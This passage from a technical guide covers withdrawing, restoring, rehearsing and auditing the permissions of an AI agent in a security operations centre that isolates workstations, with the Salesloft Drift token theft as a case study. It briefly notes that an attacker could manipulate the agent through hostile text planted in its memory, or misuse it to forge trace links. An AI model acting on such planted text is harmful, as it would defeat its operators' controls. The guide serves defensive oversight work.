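| 03:25 | The analyst finds that every target installed the same software update at 02:50. A detection rule mistook the installer for an attack. |
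| 03:53 | The SOC manager signs in and starts correcting the rule. |
| 04:05 | The false alerts stop. |
| 04:15 | The analyst has checked and released the four isolated workstations. |

At 03:08 the analyst knew only that an agent which normally isolates less than one machine a day had tried to isolate six in four minutes. The agent could have been at fault, or it could have been responding to a real outbreak. Requiring approval was reasonable in either case, because the analyst could still approve every isolation if the outbreak was real.

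The four wrong isolations cost $2,000. Without the hourly cap, the 12 requests the analyst rejected would also have gone through and cost another $6,000.

The analyst may narrow the agent's permissions but can't restore them, so the approval requirement stays in place until the accountable owner arrives at 08:30. At the agent's usual rate, there is about a one in seven chance that a real isolation will be needed in those five and a half hours. The expected cost of the delay is about $340, which is too little to justify waking the owner.

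If the two logs had not matched, the analyst would have had to disable the identity and take over the agent's investigations. Suppose ten serious alerts normally arrive between 03:15 and 08:00. At 30 minutes each, they would take five hours, slightly more than the time left, and that does not include work on the stolen credential. The company needs a second person who can start within the hour, or a rule about which alerts wait. Alerts on servers and administrators' accounts should come first.

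Manual fallback also depends on preparation. The analyst needs a personal account that can isolate machines, saved versions of the searches that the agent normally writes, and enough recent practice to use them. The company could keep an old playbook that isolates a workstation when a file matches known malware. It would catch fewer attacks than the agent, but text planted by an intruder can't change its steps. The playbook must have its own identity, or disabling the agent would disable the playbook too.

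If nobody had been on shift, the cap would have let the agent isolate five more machines every hour, or 25 before staff arrived at 08:00, at a cost of $12,500. A company without a night shift could set the gateway to require approval for everything once the agent reaches the cap and nobody answers within 15 minutes.

### The stolen Salesloft Drift tokens

The best-documented large revocation of an AI product's access involved Drift, a chat agent made by Salesloft that businesses put on their websites to talk to potential customers. Drift held OAuth tokens that gave it access to those businesses' other systems, including Salesforce, where many companies keep sales and support records.

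According to Clari/Salesloft's *Trust Center*, the attackers had access to Salesloft's GitHub account between March and June 2025. They then got into Drift's cloud environment and took the tokens. Google's *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that data was stolen from Salesforce customers from 8 August to at least 18 August. The attackers exported records in bulk and searched them for passwords and cloud access keys. They deleted their query jobs, but this didn't affect the logs.

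Accounts of the scale differ. Salesforce's *Security Advisory* (2025) describes possible access to the data of "a small number of customers", while Google's Austin Larsen told CyberScoop that Google knew of over 700 potentially affected organisations. Larsen's figure counts potential victims, so it is probably an upper estimate of how many organisations lost data.

Several companies had to revoke access, and they did so in steps:

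| Date in 2025 | Who acted | What they withdrew |
|---|---|---|
| 20 August | Salesloft with Salesforce | Drift's active access and refresh tokens for Salesforce |
| 28 August, 04:09 UTC | Salesforce | The whole connection between Drift and Salesforce |
| Later on 28 August | Salesforce | Connections to all Salesloft products |
| About 28 August | Google | Tokens for Drift Email, and Drift's connection to Google Workspace |
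| 5 September | Salesloft | Drift itself, which it took offline |

The first revocation came two days after the last theft Google described, so it prevented none of those thefts. It was also too narrow. Salesloft first told customers that the problem affected only those who had connected Drift to Salesforce, but Drift could connect to 58 outside tools, according to CyberScoop. Google later found that an attacker had used Drift Email tokens on 9 August to read email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Nineteen days after that use, Google announced that it had revoked the tokens.

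Customers were slow to learn how serious the incident was. In a notice on 20 August, Salesloft asked them to reconnect Drift to Salesforce but didn't tell them that tokens had been stolen (Krebs on Security, 2025). A customer who took this for routine maintenance had no reason to check whether data had been stolen.

Drift customers still had plenty to do after the OAuth tokens stopped working. Salesloft handled those tokens centrally, but customers who had connected Drift with API keys had to cancel the keys in each outside product themselves. Larsen and colleagues also told customers to check the logs of every connected system, search their exposed records for secrets and replace any they found. Cloudflare, one of the affected companies, found 104 of its own API tokens in the stolen data and replaced them all, although it saw no suspicious use of them.

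Once the thieves had the Drift chat agent's tokens, they didn't need the agent, so an approval step inside Drift wouldn't have stopped them. Nobody reported that the agent made a bad decision, and the case doesn't show how a SOC agent behaves under attack. But a SOC agent's credentials carry the same risk, and the tickets and logs it reads may contain passwords too. The company should therefore list every connection the agent has, including API keys, and treat all of them as exposed until it has evidence otherwise.

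Salesloft also told its customers that genuine Drift traffic came only from a published list of network addresses, so a successful connection from anywhere else was suspect. If all the isolation agent's requests leave through the gateway, the company can likewise set an alarm for successful agent connections from any address other than the gateway's.

A SOC agent supplied as a service would resemble Drift more closely, because one theft from the supplier could expose many customers. Each customer needs a way to cut the connection from its own side. Salesforce can also cut the connection for apps on its platform, and did so again in June 2026 when it noticed unusual activity in an app made by Klue (Salesforce, 2026).

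### Restoring access in stages

Salesforce reconnected Salesloft's products, except Drift, on 7 September, after the security firm Mandiant had checked Salesloft's repairs. Drift came back online on 16 September with its core chat and reporting functions, and other connections followed later. Salesloft had to reconcile data with each customer before their records could synchronise again, because the two systems had kept running separately.

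Salesloft's other AI agents kept working throughout the interruption, using the last data they had received from Salesforce. Old data may be good enough for sales research, but an isolation agent that lost access to sign-in logs and relied on an old copy could isolate the wrong machine. The gateway should therefore hold its isolations until the data is current.

Microsoft's controls don't restore access in stages. Microsoft says that re-enabling an identity restores its access and token issuance, which would give a repaired agent all its old permissions at once. The company has to set the stages at the gateway before it re-enables the identity:

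1. The agent reads alerts and proposes isolations for planted test alerts. The gateway blocks every isolation.
2. The agent works on real alerts, and an analyst approves each isolation.
3. The agent isolates workstations in the small test group without approval, under the hourly cap.
4. The accountable owner restores the remaining permissions.

The length of each stage depends on what caused the errors. The repair after the 03:00 incident was to the detection rule, so the owner could skip the test group once the false alerts had expired. Rule 5 accepts an alert for 30 minutes, and the last false one appeared at 04:05, so none could trigger an isolation after 04:35. If a new model had caused the errors, the two weeks of approvals suggested earlier would have been more suitable.

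If somebody stole the agent's credential, Microsoft advises replacing it before re-enabling the agent, or retiring the identity. The agent can then return to its old limits fairly quickly, because its decisions didn't cause the incident. If an attacker manipulated the agent with hostile text, the analyst should remove anything the attacker added to its memory and give it the same text again. The agent's actions should continue to require approval until it ignores that text in repeated tests.

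The repair also needs a test. In July 2026, Salesforce switched off some of its web chat agents because customers couldn't open the links in the agents' answers. It confirmed in a test environment that undoing a recent change solved the problem, then undid the change everywhere about two hours after the switch-off.

A person needs to handle the alerts that arrived while the agent was off. Most will be over 30 minutes old when the agent is turned back on, so it can investigate them but can't isolate the machines involved.

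### Rehearsing the withdrawal

A rehearsal shows how quickly people notice a problem and whether every system then blocks the agent. The organiser gives the agent planted alerts for spare workstations, without telling the analyst on shift which night to expect them. An observer records when the agent first isolates a workstation, when the analyst notices, when the gateway blocks the next isolation, and when somebody finishes isolating a workstation by hand.

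For the technical part, the identity team disables the agent and runs the revocation test described earlier on every connected system, both through the gateway and directly. The results might look like this, with invented times:

| System | Last accepted request after the stop |
|---|---|
| Gateway | 3 seconds |
| Ticket system | 40 seconds |
| Log search system | 58 minutes |
| Endpoint product, called directly | 88 minutes |
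| Malware lookup service | Still accepting after two hours |

The company can't report a revocation delay of 88 minutes here, because the lookup service never refused the agent. That service probably uses an API key that nobody put on the list. The team has to cancel the key there, add it to the procedure and run the test again.

A copy of the agent with the same permissions is safer to test, but it may lack an old key that only the real agent holds. The company could test a copy every quarter and the real agent once a year, on a day with enough analysts to cover its work. At the agent's usual rate, stopping it for two hours would cost about $300 in slower isolations.

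Some rehearsals should include a second failure, such as the SOC manager not answering the page, or the sign-in server being isolated so that the analyst has to stop the agent with the account of last resort. The team should also practise restoring the agent, and finish only when it has completed a planted case under its normal permissions.

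## Recording permission changes

Once the agent has its normal permissions back, nobody can tell from its settings that an analyst withdrew one for five hours during the incident. To find out later what the agent could do at 03:12 on a given night, the company needs to have recorded each change when it was made.

### What one record contains

This invented record covers the first step of the tuning described earlier, in which the agent isolates workstations in a small test group without approval:

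```
Change:       2026-041
Agent:        isolation-agent-endpoint, release 2.3
Model:        example-model-2026-08, prompt version 12
Before:       policy 17, rule 5: isolate a workstation after
              approval, at most 5 in any 60 minutes
After:        policy 18, rule 5: the same, but without approval
              for the 400 workstations in the test group
Requester:    R. Osei, SOC manager
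Approver:     M. Lind, deputy security chief, accountable owner
Applied by:   T. Novak, identity team
Reason:       approval delays each isolation by about 12 minutes
Evidence:     60 proposals, July to September, no known errors
              (report 88, saved copy)
Reverse if:   two wrong isolations in a quarter
Expires:      15 January 2027, then approval for every isolation
Decided:      5 October 2026, 10:05 UTC
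Applied:      5 October 2026, 14:30 UTC
Confirmed:    5 October 2026, 14:41 UTC, tested on one spare
              workstation inside the group and one outside it
```

The "before" and "after" fields contain the rule itself, because a note such as "approval relaxed" wouldn't let anyone restore the old rule. The record includes the agent and model versions because the evidence came from that combination. If the vendor replaces the model, the owner can search by version to find every permission that needs another review.

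The reason explains why the change was wanted, and the evidence is what persuaded the owner that the risk was acceptable. Here the reason is a 12-minute delay, which would exist even if the agent were wrong half the time. The evidence should be a saved copy, since a link to a live dashboard will show different numbers by the time anyone checks.

The company should also record requests that the owner refuses. Otherwise a manager could wait until the owner is on holiday and put the same request to a deputy who doesn't know about the refusal.

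An analyst who withdraws a permission at night has no time to fill in 15 fields. The gateway can enter the old rule, the new rule, the analyst's name and the time automatically. The analyst adds a line giving the reason and completes the remaining fields the next day.

In NIST's catalogue, the control on configuration change control, CM-3, requires the organisation to review a proposed change, document its decision and keep the record for a set period. AC-6(9) requires the organisation to log the use of privileged functions, which include altering security controls, and AU-12 covers generating the log entries.

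### Why a change needs three times

Suppose that on another night the analyst decides at 03:05 to withdraw the agent's permission to isolate workstations, and changes the rule at the gateway at 03:06. The gateway runs on two servers, and server B keeps using a stored copy of the old rule, so the agent is still able to isolate a workstation through server B at 03:12. At 03:20 the analyst confirms that both servers refuse a test request.

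| Time | Event | Allowed on paper? | Allowed in fact? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 03:05 | Analyst decides to withdraw the permission | No, from now on | Yes |
| 03:06 | Analyst applies the change | No | Only through server B |
| 03:12 | Agent isolates a workstation | No | Yes, through server B |
| 03:20 | Analyst confirms the refusals | No | No |

An auditor who saw only the first timestamp might conclude that the agent had bypassed its limits and start looking for a stolen credential, while to one who saw only the last, the isolation would look authorised.

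The middle time shows where the delay arose. The analyst applied the change within a minute, so most of the delay came from server B. If the analyst had applied it at 03:15, the isolation at 03:12 would have happened because nobody had changed the rule yet, and the company would need a faster procedure rather than a gateway repair.

Access may have ended before the confirmation time. Server B accepted a request at 03:12 and refused one at 03:20, so the revocation delay was between 7 and 15 minutes. Sending a test request every minute would have narrowed that range.

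The accountable owner answers for the isolation, because the agent was still the owner's responsibility while its permission was being withdrawn. The team that runs the gateway has to explain the slow server. The analyst acted properly and is not to blame, since the record shows that the isolation happened seven minutes after their decision. If the workstation turns out to have been infected, the isolation did no harm, but the gateway still failed to enforce the withdrawal.

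### Linking each action to its permission

The auditor could reconstruct that night only because the gateway's log identified the rule it had applied:

```
03:12:07   ISOLATE workstation WS-2214: allowed
Agent:     isolation-agent-endpoint, release 2.3
Decision:  gateway server B, policy 18, rule 5
Approval:  not required
Alert:     48390
Trace:     7c41
```

The withdrawal had created policy 19, so a log entry showing "policy 18" points to an outdated copy on server B. The gateway has to log the version it used. If the logging software looked up the newest version in the policy files instead, it would record "policy 19" and hide the fault. A hash of the policy text is safer than a number alone, because somebody could edit policy 18 without changing its number.

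*SENTINEL-RL* also logs the evidence, the time, a hash of the network's state and a "policy version" for every decision. The policy here is the trained model that chooses the next investigative step, so a company that buys such a product still needs a separate field for the permission rules.

When an action needs approval, its log entry should contain the approval number so that the auditor can compare the action with what the person approved. Podala Narasimha uses one trace number to link the original request, the model's calls, the tool calls, the approval and the target system's log entry. The gateway should assign the trace number, because if the agent assigned it, a manipulated agent could attach its action to somebody else's approved request.

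### Tickets, policy files and audit logs

Most companies already have three partial records of a permission change: the request ticket, the policy file's version history (if the company keeps one), and the identity system's audit log.

| Source | What it shows | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Ticket | Who asked, why, and who approved | Whether anyone made the change as approved |
| Policy file | The exact rule before and after, who edited and reviewed it | When the gateway loaded it, and changes made directly in a product |
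| Identity system's audit log | Who changed an account or its permissions, and when | The reason, the approval, and limits that exist only at the gateway |

If the owner approves a cap of five isolations an hour but an engineer types 50 into the policy file, the number won't look odd to someone who hasn't read the ticket. The identity system's log will have no entry for the change, because the cap exists only at the gateway. Somebody has to compare the policy file with the ticket, which contains the right number, to find the error.

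Podala Narasimha wants changes to go through pull requests, which are proposed edits that another person reviews before they take effect. This gives the company a record of each change and a way to reverse it. It doesn't cover a change that an administrator makes directly in Entra during an emergency and never adds to the file.

The company can link the three sources by putting the change number, here 2026-041, in each of them. Where a product has no field for it, the identity team can add the product's log entry number to the change record. Any logged permission change that matches no change record should then raise an alarm.

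### How Microsoft Entra logs agents

Microsoft added agents to Entra's audit log without giving them their own kinds of event. They appear as applications, service principals or users, and a property called `agentType` tells them apart:

| What somebody creates | Entry in the audit log | `agentType` |
|---|---|---|
| A blueprint for agents | Add application | `agenticApp` |
| An agent identity | Add service principal | `agenticAppInstance` |
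| A user account for an agent | Add user | `agentIDuser` |
| An ordinary application's service principal | Add service principal | `notAgentic` |

An investigator who reads only the entry's name can't distinguish the second row from the fourth. Filtering by `agentType` solves this for real agent identities, but it would hide the isolation agent, which is an ordinary application in Entra. The filter may also miss agents built in earlier versions of Microsoft's Copilot Studio and Azure AI Foundry, although Microsoft notes that some carry tags marking them as AI agents. The company's list of agents that it must disable separately should therefore include their account numbers, so that investigators can search for them.

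Older alarms can miss agents too. Microsoft's *Extend Sign-In Log Monitoring to Cover Agent Identity Traffic* warns that existing monitoring rules don't recognise the new values. A script that reads the audit log through Microsoft Graph must also send a special header, or it won't receive `agentIDuser`.

The audit log property that identifies agents can be wrong. In *Investigating suspicious AI workflows in Microsoft Entra Agent ID*, Graeber used three logs to trace a May 2026 change in which an agent identity added a secret to a blueprint it didn't belong to. The audit entry labelled both the agent and the blueprint `notAgentic`. Only the sign-in log identified the agent correctly.

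Graeber suspected that Microsoft hadn't finished the feature because Agent ID was still in preview. But *General Availability* (2026), a copy of Microsoft's release note, dates the full release to April, a month before the test. Microsoft may have fixed the label since. A company can check by changing a test agent's permissions and reading the resulting entries.

The audit entry was still useful because it listed the blueprint's secrets before and after the change, which showed which one was new. It didn't contain the network address the request came from, or any number linking it to the other logs. Graeber had to match the entries by time and by the agent's ID, which he warns is prone to error. The log of requests to Microsoft Graph filled some of the gaps by recording the address and the permission that the agent's token carried, which is direct evidence of what the agent could actually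 do. Isolation requests don't go through Graph, so the company depends mainly on its gateway's log for those.

Matching by time is hard because a log's timestamps can be later than the events they record. The audit entry's timestamp was 59 seconds later than the request that caused it. Each sign-in entry had one time for the sign-in and another for the log entry, about two minutes apart. If an investigator sorted the entries by log-entry time, the agent would appear to sign in before the blueprint whose sign-in it depended on. Errors of this size wouldn't change the finding about the isolation at 03:12, but they could change the finding for an isolation at 03:06.

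Since January 2026, Entra's audit log has also shown the mechanism that created a service principal and any licence that triggered its creation, according to Dirteam's *What's New in Entra in January 2026* (2026). Administrators can therefore tell the accounts Microsoft created automatically from those their own company made. The log doesn't give the business reason, which still has to come from the ticket.

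An agent's permissions can also change through its blueprint. Microsoft offers a setting that makes agents automatically inherit any delegated permission newly granted to their blueprint. Investigators have to search for changes to both the agent and its blueprint, because a search of the agent alone could miss such a grant.

### Detecting altered records

Someone who misuses a permission may also want to change the record of it. A hash chain makes such changes detectable. Each record contains the hash of the one before it, and its own hash is

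Hₙ = hash(Rₙ ‖ Hₙ₋₁)

where Rₙ is the text of record n and ‖ means "joined to". Here are four records with invented, shortened hashes:

| Record | Text | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Isolate workstations after approval | none | 4e1a |
| 2 | No approval for 400 workstations | 4e1a | 9c07 |
| 3 | Isolation withdrawn | 9c07 | d2b8 |
| 4 | Isolation restored | d2b8 | 61f3 |

Suppose an administrator lets the agent isolate all 4,000 workstations without approval, and later changes "400" to "4,000" in record 2 to make this look authorised. The hash of record 2 becomes, say, a5e0, but record 3 still contains the original hash, 9c07. Anyone who recalculates the chain will find a mismatch at record 3.

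The administrator can repair the mismatch because calculating a hash requires no secret. They can put a5e0 into record 3, recalculate its hash, and do the same for record 4. The chain is consistent again, but it ends in a different hash, perhaps 0b92. Only someone who had kept the old final hash, 61f3, would notice. The company must therefore keep the latest hash where the log's administrators can't change it, for example in a system that only the auditor controls.

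The saved hash also makes it possible to detect records deleted from the end of the chain. If the administrator deletes record 4, the first three records still form a valid chain, but it ends in d2b8 instead of the saved hash. Records added since the hash was last saved don't have this protection, so a company that saves it once a day leaves up to a day's changes open to rewriting. Permission changes are rare enough that the company can save the hash after each one.

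Git, a widely used version control system, chains its versions in a similar way. An administrator with enough access can still replace the history, so a company that keeps its policies in Git also needs an outside copy of the latest hash.

A signature can protect the hash as well. The Canadian version of NIST's control, reproduced in myctrl.tools' *Protection Of Audit Information*, gives the example of signing hashes with a secret key and distributing a public key to verify them. This helps only if the log's administrators can't use the secret key. *SENTINEL-RL* describes a signed ledger of this kind but reports no attempt to tamper with it.

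A chain can't show that an entry was true when somebody wrote it. If the SOC manager recorded an approval that the owner never gave, the chain would preserve the false entry. It also can't show that the log is complete, because a change that nobody recorded leaves no gap. The company has to check the log against independent sources, such as the owner's list of approvals and the systems' logs. The chain can't restore the original text of an altered entry either, so the company needs a second copy of the records.

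NIST's main control for this is AU-9. STIGViewer's *Protection of Audit Information* reproduces its text, which requires organisations to protect logs and logging tools from unauthorised access, change and deletion, and to alert named people when they detect any. Open Security Architecture lists optional additions, including cryptographic protection and write-once storage media. STIGViewer's *Store on Separate Physical Systems or Components* explains another addition, which is to keep the records on a physically separate system so that an intruder who takes over the audited system doesn't also get its logs. The company could apply this by sending the gateway's log to storage that the gateway's administrators can't edit.

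### How long to keep records, and what to leave out

Microsoft's default periods are short for this purpose:

| Log | How long Microsoft keeps it |
|---|---|
| Entra audit and sign-in logs, free licence | 7 days |
| The same logs, P1 or P2 licence | 30 days |
| Microsoft Graph activity log | Not at all unless the customer exports it |
| Entra audit records in Purview Audit (Premium) | One year by default |

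The first three rows come from Microsoft's retention page, which also states that upgrading a licence doesn't restore expired entries. Purview Audit is a separate product whose customers can extend retention to up to ten years.

The permission in the sample record expires on 15 January. With a 30-day log, the owner could then check the agent's sign-ins only from mid-December, but the decision depends on a whole quarter. Intrusions can also take longer than 30 days to discover. The Salesloft thieves broke in at least seven weeks before the first revocation.

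Change records are small and rare, so the company can keep them for as long as the agent exists and several years afterwards. It could keep the action log for a year, which covers four quarterly renewals. Some organisations will have legal minimum or maximum retention periods that override both choices.

The text of the agent's queries should be kept for a shorter period. The agent looks up the sign-ins of people who used a suspicious machine, so its log shows who came under suspicion and when, including people who had done nothing wrong. Search results may also contain passwords or private emails. Copying all of this into a log that many analysts can read would undo the limits the company had placed on the agent's own access. Podala Narasimha has tools remove keys, tokens and personal data before returning a result, which also keeps them out of any later log.

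Removing everything would make the log useless for an investigation like the one into the payroll queries in Patel's account. The company can instead divide the information:

- The action log, kept for a year, contains the type of query, the system, the period searched, the number of results and the rule that allowed it.
- A restricted store, kept for 90 days, contains the full query. Opening it requires a reason and creates its own log entry.

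A hash in the action log can link an entry to its stored query, but a plain hash of a short query gives little privacy. Anyone could hash the names of all 4,000 workstations in well under a second and see which one matches. The software should add a long random value to each query before hashing it, and store that value with the query. After 90 days, it deletes both. The hash stays in the chain, which can still be verified, but nobody can use the hash to recover the query.

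### Comparing the record with the systems

Even an unaltered record may not match what the systems enforce. Podala Narasimha lists this drift among his design's remaining risks, because the design spreads its rules over many tools. If R is the set of requests that the record allows and E the set that the systems accept, the company should look for two kinds of difference:

- E \ R contains requests that the systems accept without a recorded permission. These add to the blast radius.
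- R \ E contains requests that the record allows but the systems refuse. These slow the agent's work, or leave it deciding on less evidence.

A program can export the settings every night and compare them with the approved policy. For Entra agent identities, Datadog Security Labs' *Entra Agent ID* (2026) describes a page of granted permissions that separately lists those an administrator approved, those a user approved, and Entra roles. If the agent also has a user account, that account's roles are on another page, so a review of the first page alone could miss some of the agent's access.

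Exported settings are incomplete. When another company supplies the blueprint, its credentials don't appear in the customer's Entra. Sign-in logs show that the supplier uses a secret, but only after somebody has signed in with it. Settings also wouldn't have shown that server B was using an old copy of the rules. The nightly check should therefore send a few test requests to spare machines by every route, including some that the record allows and some that it forbids.

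The report may show one difference for the isolation agent every night, because only the gateway enforces the ban on isolating servers. The company should record it as a known difference, with an owner and an expiry date, so that analysts don't learn to ignore the report.

If drift begins at a random moment, a nightly check finds it after 12 hours on average, and a quarterly check after about 45 days. Neither detects a permission that somebody widens and restores between two checks. The alarm for changes without a change number covers that case if the system logs the change.

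When a check finds excess access, the SOC should save the evidence and then remove the access. Editing the record to match the excess access instead would let anyone widen a permission by changing the system first. If the agent needs the access, the SOC manager can request it in the normal way.

Even when a comparison shows no differences between the record and the systems, both may include a permission that nobody needs. NIST's AC-6(7) covers this separately by having organisations periodically review whether each privilege is still needed.

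The records also provide figures that show whether the company is managing its agents' permissions in practice:

| Measure | What a bad result suggests |
|---|---|
| Permissions past their expiry date | Owners aren't renewing, or the gateway isn't enforcing expiry |
| Renewals with no evidence attached | Owners are renewing out of habit |
| Time from a warning sign to a decision | Nobody is watching the signs, or the owner is hard to reach |
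| Time from a decision to confirmed enforcement | The procedure or a system is slow |
| Age of the oldest unexplained difference | Nobody is acting on the nightly report |

Before interpreting an overdue permission, reviewers need to check whether the gateway went back to requiring approval. If it did, the only effect on the company is slower isolations. Otherwise, the agent is still using a permission that nobody has renewed.

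The company should record the time taken to decide on a change separately from the time taken to enforce it. Suppose the agent's second wrong isolation of the quarter happens on Monday at 09:00, the owner demotes it on Wednesday at 09:00, and the gateway enforces this ten minutes later. Faster enforcement could save at most ten minutes of the total delay of 48 hours and ten minutes. The company should also report the slowest case along with the average, because one permission that stayed open for a month can be hard to notice when averaged with twenty quick changes.
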